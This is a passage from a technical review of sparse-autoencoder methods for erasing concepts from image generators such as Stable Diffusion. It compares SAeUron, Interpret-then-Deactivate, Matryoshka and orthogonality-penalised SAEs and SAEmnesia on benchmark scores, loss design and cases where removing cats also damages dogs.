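SAeUron removes styles very well, with a UA of 95.80%, an IRA of 99.10% and a CRA of 99.40%. ESD and UCE score higher on UA, at about 98%, but lower on IRA, at 80.97% and 60.22% respectively.

For objects, the three scores are 78.82%, 95.47% and 95.58%. SAeUron's average over both tasks is 94.03%, the highest of the ten methods that Cywiński and Deja compare. SalUn averages 92.43% but is better on objects alone. SAeUron does worse on combinations of a style and an object, and on removing several objects in turn.

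The average UA of 78.82% understates how well SAeUron removes a typical object. In Cywiński and Deja's per-object results, 12 of the 20 objects have a UA above 89%. Five objects account for nearly four fifths of the failed removals. After attempted removal, the classifier still recognises humans in 91.4% of pictures, statues in 73.0%, trees in 67.2%, butterflies in 53.4% and towers in 50.0%. SAeUron already suppresses at least 20 latents for each of these objects except butterflies, so selecting too few latents is unlikely to be the main reason for the failures.

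Results outside the benchmark suggest that the method needs a concept with a distinct appearance. Cywiński and Deja trained another SAE for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and tested it on I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. An automatic detector found 743 exposed body parts in the original model's images and 18 after SAeUron suppressed latents for nudity. For inappropriate content as a whole, including hate and harassment, the share of offending images fell only from 46.9% to 44.6%. They argue that this drop was small because the latents represent visible features, such as ears or whiskers, and no such feature corresponds to harassment.

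### Cats, dogs and rabbits

Latents for ears and whiskers are poorly suited to removing cats, because other animals have ears and whiskers too. Cywiński and Deja used GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to describe the latents that SAeUron selects for rabbits, and the descriptions were about faces, eyes and ears. Removing one animal severely damages pictures of others. Each row below gives the percentage of pictures in which the classifier still recognises each animal after SAeUron removes one of them.

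| Removed | Cats | Dogs | Rabbits | Fishes | Frogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.6 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 99.6 | 97.8 |
| Dogs | 4.2 | 0.0 | 92.8 | 99.6 | 97.0 |
| Rabbits | 0.0 | 99.2 | 0.2 | 12.6 | 51.0 |
| Fishes | 99.4 | 100.0 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| Frogs | 99.0 | 100.0 | 54.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 |

Removing cats also removes dogs and rabbits almost as thoroughly. Yet the average accuracy on the 19 objects that should have remained is still 87.5%, and in-domain retain accuracy (IRA) over all 20 removals is 95.47%.

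Cywiński and Deja treat this as the main limitation of their method and looked for its cause in the selected latents. During the first ten of the 100 denoising steps, SAeUron selects the same latent, number 17,704, for both cats and dogs. This latent is active on the heads of both animals. In later steps, the latents for one animal are inactive or much weaker on the other. If this analysis used the tuned setting for cats, which allows one latent per step, the head latent must have ranked first for cats in those early steps. It would then be like the strong shared latent in the worked example, and selecting fewer latents couldn't have prevented the problem.

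This account fits the timing, since the early steps set the rough layout of a picture and a head lost during them may never return. But Cywiński and Deja don't report the obvious check of leaving latent 17,704 unchanged and seeing whether the model can still generate dogs.

The account also explains only one pair of animals. Resemblance between animals doesn't predict the overall pattern well. Removing fishes ruins images of rabbits but leaves those of cats intact. Removing cats also ruins images of rabbits, while removing dogs leaves them mostly intact. Fishes and rabbits may share a latent for some shape or texture, or the very strong multiplier for fishes, −30, may turn a weak overlap into a large change.

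Cywiński and Deja note that removing either cats or dogs makes the model worse at generating the other animal across the methods tested on UnlearnCanvas, including those that use no SAE. Some of the interference may therefore come from features that the generator uses for both animals. An SAE with better separated latents could reduce the rest.

### Three sets of results for one system

Later papers report SAeUron's object scores from their own runs, and one set of results is very different from the original.

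| Who ran SAeUron | UA | IRA | CRA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and Deja | 78.82 | 95.47 | 95.58 | 89.96 |
| *SAEmnesia* | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 82.29 |
| Kim and colleagues | 77.35 | 95.68 | 95.20 | 89.41 |

Kim and colleagues' scores are all within 1.5 points of the published ones. The run in *SAEmnesia*, which used the released code and trained SAEs, removes more of the target but also does much more damage to everything else, with a CRA 21 points below the published one. *SAEmnesia* also gives two values for SAeUron's UA on ordinary prompts, 87.16% in its main comparison and 83.70% in a test of adversarial prompts.

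More aggressive settings would shift the scores this way, since suppressing more latents or using a stronger multiplier tends to raise UA and lower the other two. But they probably don't explain the whole shift, because even the most aggressive settings in Cywiński and Deja's tuning results for cats, dogs and towers left CRA above 91%. Decoding without the reconstruction error could also produce this pattern by degrading every picture, but *SAEmnesia* doesn't say whether its run included the error term.

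How much *SAEmnesia* improves on SAeUron depends on which SAeUron results are used as the baseline. *SAEmnesia* reports an average of 91.51% for its own method on objects, 9.22 points higher than its own run of SAeUron, with improvements on all three scores. Compared with SAeUron's published result, the average is 1.55 points higher. UA is 15.8 points higher, but IRA is 4.1 points lower and CRA 7.1 points lower, so the method removes objects more completely but does more damage to other concepts.

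The lower baseline is worth keeping alongside the published one. If something in the *SAEmnesia* set-up lowered SAeUron's scores, it may have lowered the new method's scores too, and a comparison within one set-up holds such things constant. The safest claims are those that hold in both comparisons, as the higher UA does here. A gain of two or three points over a SAeUron score copied from another paper is weak evidence, because runs of the same system differ by about ten points in UA and IRA and by 21 in CRA.

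## Reducing overlap without concept labels

There are two ways to keep concept removal from affecting shared latents without labelling any training data: selecting latents more carefully after training, or changing the training loss so that latents mix less. SAeUron's importance score takes the first approach, but it can still select shared latents.

### Excluding latents that normal prompts use

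Interpret-then-Deactivate, which Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, rules out shared latents. Its SAE works on the text encoder instead of the U-Net. The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, called embeddings, before denoising begins. Tian and colleagues chose it partly because the prompt's embedding largely determines what appears in the picture. They also argue that even a small change inside the U-Net can have unexpected effects, since the U-Net runs at every denoising step.

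Tian and colleagues trained the SAE on the output of the eighth of the encoder's 12 blocks, which gives one vector per token (a word or part of a word). The SAE has 524,288 latents, about 683 times the vector's length, and keeps 64 active. Training took 56 minutes on one graphics card. The training text had no labels, but they chose it to suit the task. It combined picture captions with prompts naming 200 celebrities and 200 artists, and the people they later removed were among those 200 celebrities.

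To find the latents for a concept $C$, such as "Bill Clinton", the method runs the name through the SAE and takes each latent's highest activation on any token $C_h$ of the name:

$$s_i(C) = \max_h\, s_i(C_h)$$

The $K_{\text{sel}}$ latents with the highest values form the set $F(C)$. The method builds the same kind of set for every entry in a retain set $R$, a list of names and captions whose pictures should not change. It then removes all of those latents from the target's set:

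$$\hat{F}(C) = F(C) \setminus \bigcup_{r \in R} F(r)$$

For several targets at once, it suppresses the union of their remaining sets, with no further training.

When Tian and colleagues removed 50 celebrities, the retain set consisted of 100 other celebrities and 1,000 captions. Bill Murray and Bill Nye are in the retain set, so the latents selected for Bill Clinton exclude any that rank highly for the name "Bill". Only latents that distinguish Clinton from everything in the retain set can remain.

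In the worked example with 20 objects, this rule excludes the animal latent as long as dogs are in the retain set. But the rule protects only concepts in that set. If it includes dogs but not rabbits, a latent that cats share with rabbits but not with dogs would remain in the target's set.

### The autoencoder as a detector

The method multiplies the activations of the selected latents by a suppression multiplier $\gamma$ and decodes the result. Unlike SAeUron, it does not add back the reconstruction error, so it would slightly change even a prompt that activates none of the selected latents. Tian and colleagues avoid this by using the SAE to detect which prompts contain a target.

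Write $e$ for the original embedding, $\hat{e}$ for the decoded version after suppression and $r$ for the ordinary reconstruction error. The difference between the two embeddings is

$$e - \hat{e} = r + (1 - \gamma) \sum_{i \in \hat{F}} s_i\, d_i .$$

On an ordinary prompt the selected latents are inactive and only $r$ remains. On a target prompt, a multiplier of −2 adds three times the selected latents' contribution. The method compares the squared length of this difference with a threshold. A large difference marks the prompt as a target, and the generator receives $\hat{e}$. Otherwise it receives the original $e$, and the SAE has no effect on the picture. (The paper's formula for the detector doesn't say which side of the threshold means "target", but the method only makes sense this way round.)

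A stronger multiplier should therefore make targets easier to detect. Tian and colleagues tested values from −8 to 0, setting the threshold for each so that the detector missed no target. Below −1, the detector worked well on the retained celebrities, artists and captions. Below −2, it also correctly classified more than 95% of 10,000 prompts by real Stable Diffusion users as ordinary. Narrower SAEs, with as few as 32,768 latents, were worse at distinguishing target prompts from the rest, and their latents were active on more tokens.

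### Results for celebrities, artists and nudity

After Interpret-then-Deactivate removed 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4, an automatic celebrity detector recognised none of them. It recognised the 100 retained celebrities in 89.12% of their pictures, the same rate as with the original generator. The closest competitor was CPE, which trains an extra module for each removed concept. With CPE, the detector recognised the removed celebrities in 0.37% of pictures and the retained ones in 88.26%. On the user prompts, which were not in the SAE's training text, Interpret-then-Deactivate had an FID of 0.91 and CPE had 4.18. When the styles of 100 artists were removed instead, the FIDs were 1.07 and 5.72.

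These results are better evidence that the detector works than that the suppression is precise. When the detector doesn't flag a prompt, the generated image is unchanged, so a good detector alone is enough for near-perfect retention. The 100 celebrities used to test retention are the same 100 as in the retain set, and their names were in the training text. The user prompts are a fairer test, but presumably few of them mention anything close to the targets.

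Removal is harder when a prompt contains both a target and something to keep. The whole prompt then goes through the SAE, and what remains depends on the latents. Tian and colleagues' celebrity prompts name one person each, so the scores don't cover a picture of Bill Clinton next to Bill Murray. Their sample pictures show mixed results. For "An oil painting of Adam Driver", SAEs on blocks 6 to 10 removed the actor but kept a painting of a person. When used to remove an artist's style, SAEs on the same blocks produced a photo of a person, even though the original pictures contained no people.

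For nudity, the method left 18 exposed body parts in the images generated from the I2P prompts, the same total as SAeUron. The removal was uneven, since ten of the 18 were male genitalia, compared with seven for the original generator. UnlearnDiff, an attack that searches for prompts that bring a removed concept back, succeeded against the method 12.61% of the time, compared with 21.13% for the next best of the six methods in that test.

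### When a target has no latent of its own

The exclusion rule can leave nothing to suppress. If every latent in the target's set also belongs to a retained concept, $\hat{F}(C)$ is empty and the sum in the detector's formula is zero. The detector then treats the target prompt as ordinary and passes it on unchanged. Tian and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their equations. The retention scores would not reveal the failure, because nothing would be damaged.

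Celebrity names are unlikely to cause this problem, because a full name is usually distinctive and an SAE with half a million latents has room for it. Kinds of animal are riskier. In the parts dictionary, the rule excludes the latent for $a$ but leaves the one for $c$ to represent cats. But if cats differ from other animals only in their combination of shared features, a retain set with enough other animals would exclude every latent for cats. A longer retain set protects more concepts but also makes this outcome more likely.

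The exclusion rule could also leave too few latents to remove a concept. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), which looks for latents in the cross-attention blocks of a diffusion model, found one latent whose suppression removes nudity but no single latent whose suppression fully removes churches. It suggests that a concept tends to need several latents when it has little training data or a varied appearance. If a retained concept such as castles used most of the latents for churches, the rule would exclude those latents, and suppressing the rest would only partly remove churches.

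A softer rule avoids the empty set by giving each latent a continuous weight. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026), which removes concepts from video generators, compares target prompts with related prompts that lack the target, and gives larger weights to latents that are more specific to the target. A shared latent can still contribute, so the target is less likely to survive erasure, but some of the damage to other concepts may return.

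Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, also train an SAE on the text encoder, but they don't filter out shared latents. They encode the name of the unwanted concept, multiply all its active latents by a negative number $\lambda$, decode them and add the result to the prompt's embedding. This shifts every prompt's embedding by the same amount, whether or not the prompt contains the concept. In the two-animal example, a $\lambda$ of −1 for cats would take the animal part out of every dog. On I2P, the method reduced the rate of nudity from 17.8% to 0.36%, although they had trained the SAE on the same prompts. The FID on ordinary captions rose from 16.71 to 18.67, whereas in Tian and colleagues' nudity test the FID hardly changed (14.73 before and 14.64 after). One would expect a larger rise from a method that skips both the filter and the detector, but the two set-ups differ in too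 many other ways to be sure of the cause.

### Nested dictionaries

Better selection can't help if the SAE has no suitable latent to select. Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, change the training instead. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require several prefixes of the list to reconstruct the input on their own. In their largest experiment, the prefixes are the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536. If $M$ is the set of prefix lengths, the loss is

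$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \hat{x}_m = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i \le m} \hat{z}_i\, d_i .$$

With only the full length in $M$, this is the plain SAE's loss.

The earlier absorption example, in which the cat latent takes over a share $\delta$ of the animal direction, makes the effect easy to calculate. Put the animal latent in the first prefix and the cat latent outside it. On a cat, the first prefix can then reconstruct only $(1 - \delta)\,a$, and its squared error is

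$$\lVert a + c - (1 - \delta)\,a \rVert_2^2 = 1 + \delta^2 .$$

The error is smallest at $\delta = 0$, where the animal latent is fully active on cats, but an L1 penalty still favors some absorption. If the penalty has weight $\beta$ and applies once to the full list of latents, the part of the loss that depends on $\delta$ is $\delta^2 - \beta\delta$, which is lowest at $\delta = \beta/2$. A small penalty therefore leaves a small amount of absorption, whereas in a plain SAE any penalty pushes $\delta$ to 1. With TopK, absorption frees a slot among the active latents, but the nested loss increases the error that absorption causes.

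The nested loss also has a drawback. Matryoshka SAEs hedge more, and a likely reason is that a short prefix is in effect a narrow SAE.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, so that a specific feature appeared only with its more general parent. In the plain SAE, the parent's latent switched off when a child feature was present. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost perfectly. They found the same contrast in a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the one for female words was no longer active on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had specific latents for names like "Lily", but its general latent for female words stayed active on those names.

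They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and repeated the first-letter test for absorption. With an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an otherwise similar SAE with batch-wise TopK. Feature splitting also fell, from about three latents per letter to one. However, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the other SAE, and took about 50% longer to train.

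Another of their tests is closer to concept removal. They set the latents specific to one class of text to zero and measured how much accuracy fell for classifiers of that class and of other classes. In a clean removal, only the classifier for the target class gets worse. The Matryoshka SAEs did better on this test than all six other designs.

For cats and dogs, the benefit of a Matryoshka SAE would come from the change to the cat latent. Its decoder direction would no longer contain $a$, so suppressing it wouldn't remove the animal part of a dog in the same patch. Cats and dogs would still share an animal latent, which would be active on more animals than before because it would now activate on cats too. The user would still have to select the cat latent and leave the animal latent alone, but SAeUron's importance score ranks the two almost equally.

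*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that ordering the latents through nested training doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will appear in another training run or at another sparsity level. Somebody who retrains the SAE would therefore have to find the latents for each concept again.

### Penalising similar decoder directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, keep a single dictionary and penalise pairs of latents whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) trains language-model SAEs with a simple penalty of the same kind, which adds up the squared products of all pairs of directions:

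$$\lambda \sum_{i \ge j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

The terms with $i = j$ depend only on the lengths of the directions, and the others are zero when the two directions are at right angles. In the two-animal example, the parts dictionary has no overlap. The two directions in the merged dictionary have a cosine of 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the sum. With full absorption, the cat latent points along $a + c$ and has a cosine of 0.71 with the animal latent, which adds 0.5. The penalty therefore favours the parts dictionary over both alternatives, even though the alternatives need fewer active latents.

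For an SAE with 20,480 latents, this sum has about 210 million terms, and the number of terms grows with the square of the width. The compute needed for the penalty in *OrtSAE* grows only in proportion to the width, so calculating the penalty can't involve comparing every pair of latents at each training step.

Korznikov and colleagues report 65% less absorption, 15% less composition (latents that combine independent features, such as "blue square") and 9% more distinct features than with traditional SAEs. Composition may fall less than absorption because composed latents overlap less than absorbed ones. "Blue square" and "blue circle" share one feature out of two, for a cosine of 0.5, so a penalty on high cosines affects them less. The drop in absorption is smaller than the roughly 90% that Bussmann and colleagues' figures imply for Matryoshka SAEs, but the two results come from different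 experiments.

Perfect separation is impossible because a space with 1,280 dimensions has room for only 1,280 directions at right angles to one another. This matters little in practice, since the typical cosine among 20,480 well-spread directions could be as low as 0.03. It is a more serious problem that the generator's own features may not be at right angles. If the features for two animals really do overlap, the penalty pushes their latents away from the correct directions. *C²R* (2026) argues that OrtSAE applies the same pressure to all latents and can destroy rare ones too early in training, and it proposes an adaptive penalty instead.

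Even when the penalty works as intended, it prevents only one kind of damage. If the cat latent is wrongly active on a dog and its direction is at right angles to $a$ and $d$, suppressing it does little harm to the dog's representation. But the animal latent can be at right angles to every other latent and still be active on both cats and dogs, so suppressing it to remove cats also affects dogs. The penalty doesn't prevent this sharing because it acts only on the direction a latent adds, not on when the latent is active.

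### A removal test on objects

The best evidence on whether label-free training helps remove concepts from images is a small experiment by Kim and colleagues. They mention OrtSAE but test only the Matryoshka loss, which they compare with a plain SAE and with their own method, SAEParate. SAEParate adds a contrastive loss that uses concept labels to make the latent activations of different concepts less alike. They train all the SAEs on one-eighth of the usual prompts. The last column gives the centroid similarity, which measures how alike the average latent activations of different objects are.

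| Training | Labels | UA | IRA | CRA | Average | Centroid similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | No | 58.14 | 96.74 | 97.45 | 84.11 | 0.73 |
| Matryoshka | No | 81.18 | 95.61 | 91.06 | 89.28 | 0.30 |
| Contrastive loss only | Yes | 83.82 | 95.23 | 91.55 | 90.20 | 0.71 |
| SAEParate | Yes | 95.59 | 96.48 | 93.46 | 95.18 | 0.06 |
| SAEParate with Matryoshka | Yes | 93.14 | 97.43 | 94.39 | 94.99 | 0.02 |

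The Matryoshka loss raises UA by 23 points without any labels, and adding SAEParate raises it by another 12. About two thirds of the total gain in UA therefore needs no labels. For the average of the three scores, the label-free share is a little under half (5.2 of 10.9 points).

The share is smaller for the average because the Matryoshka SAE removes more of the target but does slightly more damage to everything else, lowering IRA by 1.1 points and CRA by 6.4. This pattern is consistent with less feature splitting, since a few latents would then cover more of the target. It shows no sign of less latent sharing, which should have raised IRA. Kim and colleagues give only averages over all objects for this test, so some closely related pairs, such as cats and dogs, may have improved.

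The rest of the gain depends on SAEParate's encoder as well as its labels, since the encoder is deeper than a plain SAE's. With the plain encoder, training with the contrastive loss gives an average of 90.20%, less than one percentage point above the Matryoshka SAE. Labels therefore have a clear advantage over this label-free method only when combined with the deeper encoder.

Kim and colleagues conclude that SAEParate and the Matryoshka loss complement each other. Their combined results support this when compared with the Matryoshka SAE alone, but not when compared with SAEParate alone. Adding the Matryoshka loss to SAEParate raises both retention scores by about a point, lowers UA by 2.5 points and leaves the average almost unchanged.

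Centroid similarity is a poor predictor of how well a loss removes targets. The Matryoshka loss lowers the similarity from 0.73 to 0.30, while the contrastive loss with the ordinary encoder barely changes it, yet the two remove targets about equally well.

The small training set makes it hard to say how far the label-free gain would carry over to normal use. SAeUron's published average with all the prompts is 89.96%, slightly higher than the Matryoshka SAE's average with one-eighth of them. The Matryoshka loss may therefore mostly make up for a shortage of data, and if so, its advantage would shrink on the full set. Kim and colleagues ran the Matryoshka comparison only on the reduced set, so the finding that almost half of the average gain needs no labels applies only when training prompts are scarce.

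## SAEmnesia and G-SAE: assigning one latent to each concept

With concept labels, training can fix in advance which latent each concept will use. SAEmnesia does this for Stable Diffusion by assigning one latent to each object and style, then training that latent to be active whenever its concept is in the picture. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich et al., 2025) introduced Guided Sparse Autoencoders (G-SAE), which do much the same in a language model. Both methods concentrate each concept in a single latent better than a plain SAE does. They are less successful at keeping that latent inactive on closely related concepts, and SAEmnesia's labelled loss has no term for this.

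### Choosing the latents

SAEmnesia starts from a plain SAE of the same size as SAeUron's, trained on the object block, up.1.1. It calculates SAeUron's importance score for every latent and assigns each of the 70 objects and styles in UnlearnCanvas its highest-scoring latent. Labels are easy to get because the prompts used to generate the training pictures name the object and the style.

This rule can assign the same latent to two concepts. If SAeUron's shared head latent, number 17,704, had the highest score for both cats and dogs, fine-tuning would start with both animals assigned to that latent.

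### The added losses

Fine-tuning adds three terms to the plain SAE's loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAEmnesia}} = \mathcal{L} + \beta\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}} + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DC}}\right) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{L1}}$$

The concept-assignment loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}}$, makes a latent more active on its own concept. Suppose a patch comes from a picture with the set of concepts $T$, such as cats and Cubism. If $i_c$ is the latent assigned to concept $c$ and $z_{i_c}$ is its activation before TopK, the loss for that patch is

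$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{c \in T} -\log \sigma(z_{i_c}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

For a single concept, this loss is 0.69 when the activation is 0 and 0.05 when it is 3. Raising the activation further barely reduces the loss, so training pushes it upward less and less.

The decorrelation loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DC}}$, is meant to keep object latents and style latents independent of each other. For every pair of one object latent and one style latent, it takes the correlation $\rho$ between their activations across a batch, and then averages over the pairs:

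$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DC}} = \frac{1}{20 \times 50} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{objects}} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{styles}} \rho(i, j)$$

The L1 term penalises the size of all latent activations, so that most latents stay inactive.

*SAEmnesia* compares 27 combinations of the three weights and chooses $\beta$ = 3, $\eta$ = 0.1 and $\lambda$ = 0.01. The weight on the assignment loss, $\beta$, can't be too large. With $\beta$ = 10, the generator produced completely white images.

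### What the losses leave out

The assignment loss covers only the concepts that are present. For a dog example, it includes the dog latent's activation but not the cat latent's, so it does not penalize a cat latent for being active on dogs.

For example, the merged cat latent from the two-animal case has an activation of 1.41 on cats and 0.71 on dogs, and its assignment loss on cats is 0.22. If training doubles its response to everything, the activations become 2.83 and 1.41, and the loss falls to 0.06 even though the latent is now twice as active on dogs.

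The L1 term pushes the cat latent down on dogs, but only weakly. If the term is a plain sum of activations, its gradient is 0.01. On a cat patch with one object label and one style label, the assignment loss pushes a barely active latent up with a gradient of 0.75, 75 times as strong. The reconstruction loss can also keep the cat latent inactive on dogs, but this effect is weaker if the latent's decoder direction includes the animal part, because that part helps reconstruct a dog.

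Decorrelation doesn't fill this gap, because it applies to the 1,000 object-style pairs but to none of the 190 object-object pairs. A similar penalty between objects would have detected the merged latents. If cats and dogs each make up a twentieth of the data, the activations of the two merged latents have a correlation of 0.78, compared with −0.05 for two latents that are each active on only one of the animals.

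The pairs that the decorrelation term covers were probably already less of a problem, because the training prompts combine every object with every style equally often. Removing the term lowers the three benchmark scores by only 0.9 to 2.1 points.

The labels are also coarse. SAEmnesia trains on single patches but takes each patch's label from the prompt for the whole picture, so a patch of sofa behind a cat is labeled "cats" too. No loss term specifically lowers the cat latent on similar sofas in other pictures. The coarse labels don't seem to have done much harm in the paper's sample heatmaps for architectures and rabbits, where the assigned latent covers the object more completely and consistently than the plain SAE's top latent.

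### Results on objects

For objects, SAEmnesia has a UA of 94.65%, an IRA of 91.39% and a CRA of 88.48%, which average 91.51%. That average is 9.22 points above the SAeUron run in *SAEmnesia* and about 1.6 points above the results in the later version of Cywiński and Deja's SAeUron paper. The first version of their paper, from January 2025, had lower object scores of 84.23%, 90.05% and 76.78%, which are much closer to the run in *SAEmnesia* and put SAEmnesia's lead at 7.8 points.

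UA also varies a lot for SAEmnesia, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points over four random seeds. It is 91.75% for the same version in the paper's table of variants, and 97.60% before the attack in a test of adversarial prompts.

SAEmnesia averages 98.19% on styles, compared with 98.10% for SAeUron. There was little room for improvement because SAeUron already removes most styles with one latent.

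There is good evidence that the assigned latents represent more of their concepts. For flowers, the highest importance score rises from 0.0166 to 0.0404, which means the latent's share of all activity is about four percentage points larger on flowers than elsewhere. The assignment loss should produce this increase, but it doesn't rule out latent sharing, since a latent shared with one other object can still score highly.

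*SAEmnesia* also reports that, at most denoising steps, a nearest-neighbour classifier identified objects nearly as accurately from only the top-scoring latent for each object as from all latents. Each assigned latent therefore carries most of the information needed to recognise its object. The test doesn't show whether other latents carry the same information. If they do, the generator may still draw the object after the assigned latent is suppressed.

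### Smaller multipliers and a shorter search

The average suppression multiplier for objects is −21.25 in SAeUron and −6.60 in SAEmnesia. The smaller multiplier does not necessarily mean a much weaker intervention, because the suppression rule also multiplies by the latent's average activation on the target, which the assignment loss raises.

In an earlier example, a latent's average activation on cats was 0.5, and a multiplier of −15 changed an activation of 2 to −15. Suppose fine-tuning makes the latent active at strength 4 on half of the patches, which raises its average to 2. A multiplier of −5, a third as large as before, then produces a larger change, from 4 to −40.

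In sample pictures from Cassano and colleagues, SAEmnesia causes severe visual faults when it removes horses with a strongly negative multiplier, and weaker multipliers don't fully remove the horses. The sample pictures in *SAEmnesia* itself were made with milder settings than those used for the benchmark scores. They use a multiplier of −1 and apply the SAE only in the last 25 denoising steps, which the paper says is to reduce artifacts.

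Part of the damage may come from decoding. Cassano and colleagues, three of whom also worked on SAEmnesia, give a formula for both SAeUron and SAEmnesia that replaces the activation with the decoded latents and doesn't add back the reconstruction error. If their code works the same way, every patch loses whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

SAEmnesia's clearest practical gain is that it needs less tuning. SAeUron has seven possible multipliers and can suppress up to 30 latents, which gives 210 settings to test for each object. SAEmnesia always suppresses one latent, so it has only seven. Limiting SAeUron to one latent would also leave seven settings, but that never gave a UA above 63.3% in Cywiński and Deja's tuning results. SAEmnesia is slower to train, taking 385 milliseconds per step compared with 71 for a plain SAE.

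### Removing nine objects in turn

If each concept has its own latent, removing several concepts should cause less interference. *SAEmnesia* tests this by removing nine objects one at a time, starting with bears, cats and flowers, while continuing to suppress the earlier targets.

With all nine targets removed, SAEmnesia is better at keeping them out of the pictures, with a UA of 92.4% against 64% for SAeUron. Its retention, the average of IRA and CRA, is also higher, at 60.9% against 48.4%.

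The evidence for less interference is weaker. When only one object is removed, retention averages 89.9% for SAEmnesia and 79.9% for SAeUron in the same paper. By the ninth removal, retention has fallen almost as much for SAEmnesia (29 points) as for SAeUron (about 31 points).

Styles hold up much better. After six styles are removed in turn, UA is 99.0% for SAEmnesia and 97.2% for SAeUron.

### The cat–dog test

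*SAEmnesia* also tests cats and dogs, the pair of animals that caused SAeUron the most trouble, by counting the denoising steps at which the same latent is the most active one for both. SAeUron has ten such steps. The table gives this count and the benchmark scores for objects for several ways of training the SAE. Every SAEmnesia variant except the one trained from scratch is fine-tuned from a plain SAE.

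| Training | UA | IRA | CRA | Steps with a shared top latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 10 |
| SAEmnesia, chosen variant | 91.75 | 93.16 | 88.60 | 10 |
| Same losses, trained from scratch | 92.95 | 91.48 | 88.12 | 3 |
| No decorrelation | 90.90 | 92.11 | 86.46 | 14 |
| No decorrelation, object labels only | 95.75 | 85.92 | 75.09 | 3 |
| Cross-entropy over all latents, object labels only | 94.55 | 87.44 | 57.71 | 0 |
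| Assignment loss after TopK, no decorrelation | 66.85 | 96.76 | 92.95 | 0 |

The chosen variant still has ten shared steps, so by this measure assigning a latent to each animal hasn't separated cats from dogs at all. This is consistent with the losses, which don't penalize a cat latent for being active on dogs.

Cross-entropy does include such a penalty. It treats the assigned latent as the right answer among all $n$ latents:

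$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_{i_c}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{z_j}}$$

This loss falls when the assigned latent becomes more active or any other latent becomes less active. On a patch showing a dog, it pushes down the cat latent and any shared animal latent. It also pushes down the latents for background and style, which the SAE needs to reconstruct the patch.

Cross-entropy pushes the assigned latent's activation up strongly because there are 20,480 latents. If that activation is 3 and all the others are zero, the cross-entropy is still 6.93, whereas the assignment loss would be 0.05. Even at an activation of 10, the cross-entropy is 0.66. The object latent probably crowds out the rest of the picture, which would explain why CRA falls to 57.71%. Missing style labels explain only part of the fall, since the assignment loss with object labels alone gives a CRA of 75.09%.

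Applying the assignment loss after TopK also gives zero shared steps, but UA drops to 66.85%. TopK sets most latents to zero before this loss is calculated, so the loss can't strengthen an assigned latent on patches where TopK has zeroed it. That would leave the latents closer to those of a plain SAE, which is consistent with this variant retaining other concepts best.

Training from scratch looks like the best compromise. With the same losses as the chosen variant, it has three shared steps instead of ten, slightly higher UA, and slightly lower retention scores. Fine-tuning starts with the latents the plain SAE has already learned, which may include a latent for the heads of both animals.

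The count is a crude measure because it depends only on which latent ranks first. A cat latent could rank second on every dog without adding to the count. The count also doesn't identify the shared latent. If that latent is assigned to cats, suppressing it also damages the dog concept. If it isn't assigned to either animal, SAEmnesia doesn't suppress it, and part of the cat concept may remain.

### Concepts that don't fit one latent

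Kim and colleagues object that assigning one latent to each concept can be too restrictive when the meaning of a concept is spread over several features. SAEmnesia's results on nudity support this objection. On the I2P prompts, suppressing the top latent left 47 exposed body parts, while suppressing two latents left 9. SAeUron left 18. *SAEmnesia* links this result to the SAE's training data, which included only two prompts about nudity, "naked man" and "naked woman".

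Two latents are still far fewer than the 205 that SAeUron needed for the same task. But the multiplier grew in magnitude from −49 with one latent to −600 with two. The paper lists the same FID, 14.72, for both settings, so it's hard to tell how the much stronger intervention affects image quality.

The paper acknowledges several limits. The method may need changes to work with newer generators built on transformers instead of a U-Net. Only concepts in the training labels get an assigned latent, so for a new concept the user must either train the SAE again or look for the highest-scoring latent afterwards, as SAeUron does. Similar concepts within a group, such as two animals, also continue to interfere with each other. The paper suggests adding a decorrelation penalty between objects that is stronger for more similar pairs.

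The last limit is the number of concepts. SAEmnesia assigns latents to 70 concepts, while an open-ended system might need 20,000 or more. In an SAE with 20,480 latents, that would leave at most 480 for everything unlabeled. A wider SAE would have more room, but *SAEmnesia* predicts that keeping so many assignments stable and separate would be harder than making room for them.

### Penalising a latent when its concept is absent

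G-SAE adds the penalty that SAEmnesia's assignment loss lacks. Härle and colleagues developed it for language models, and Cassano and colleagues later adapted it to Stable Diffusion. G-SAE reserves the first few latents, one for each concept, instead of looking for the best existing latent, so two concepts can't end up with the same one.

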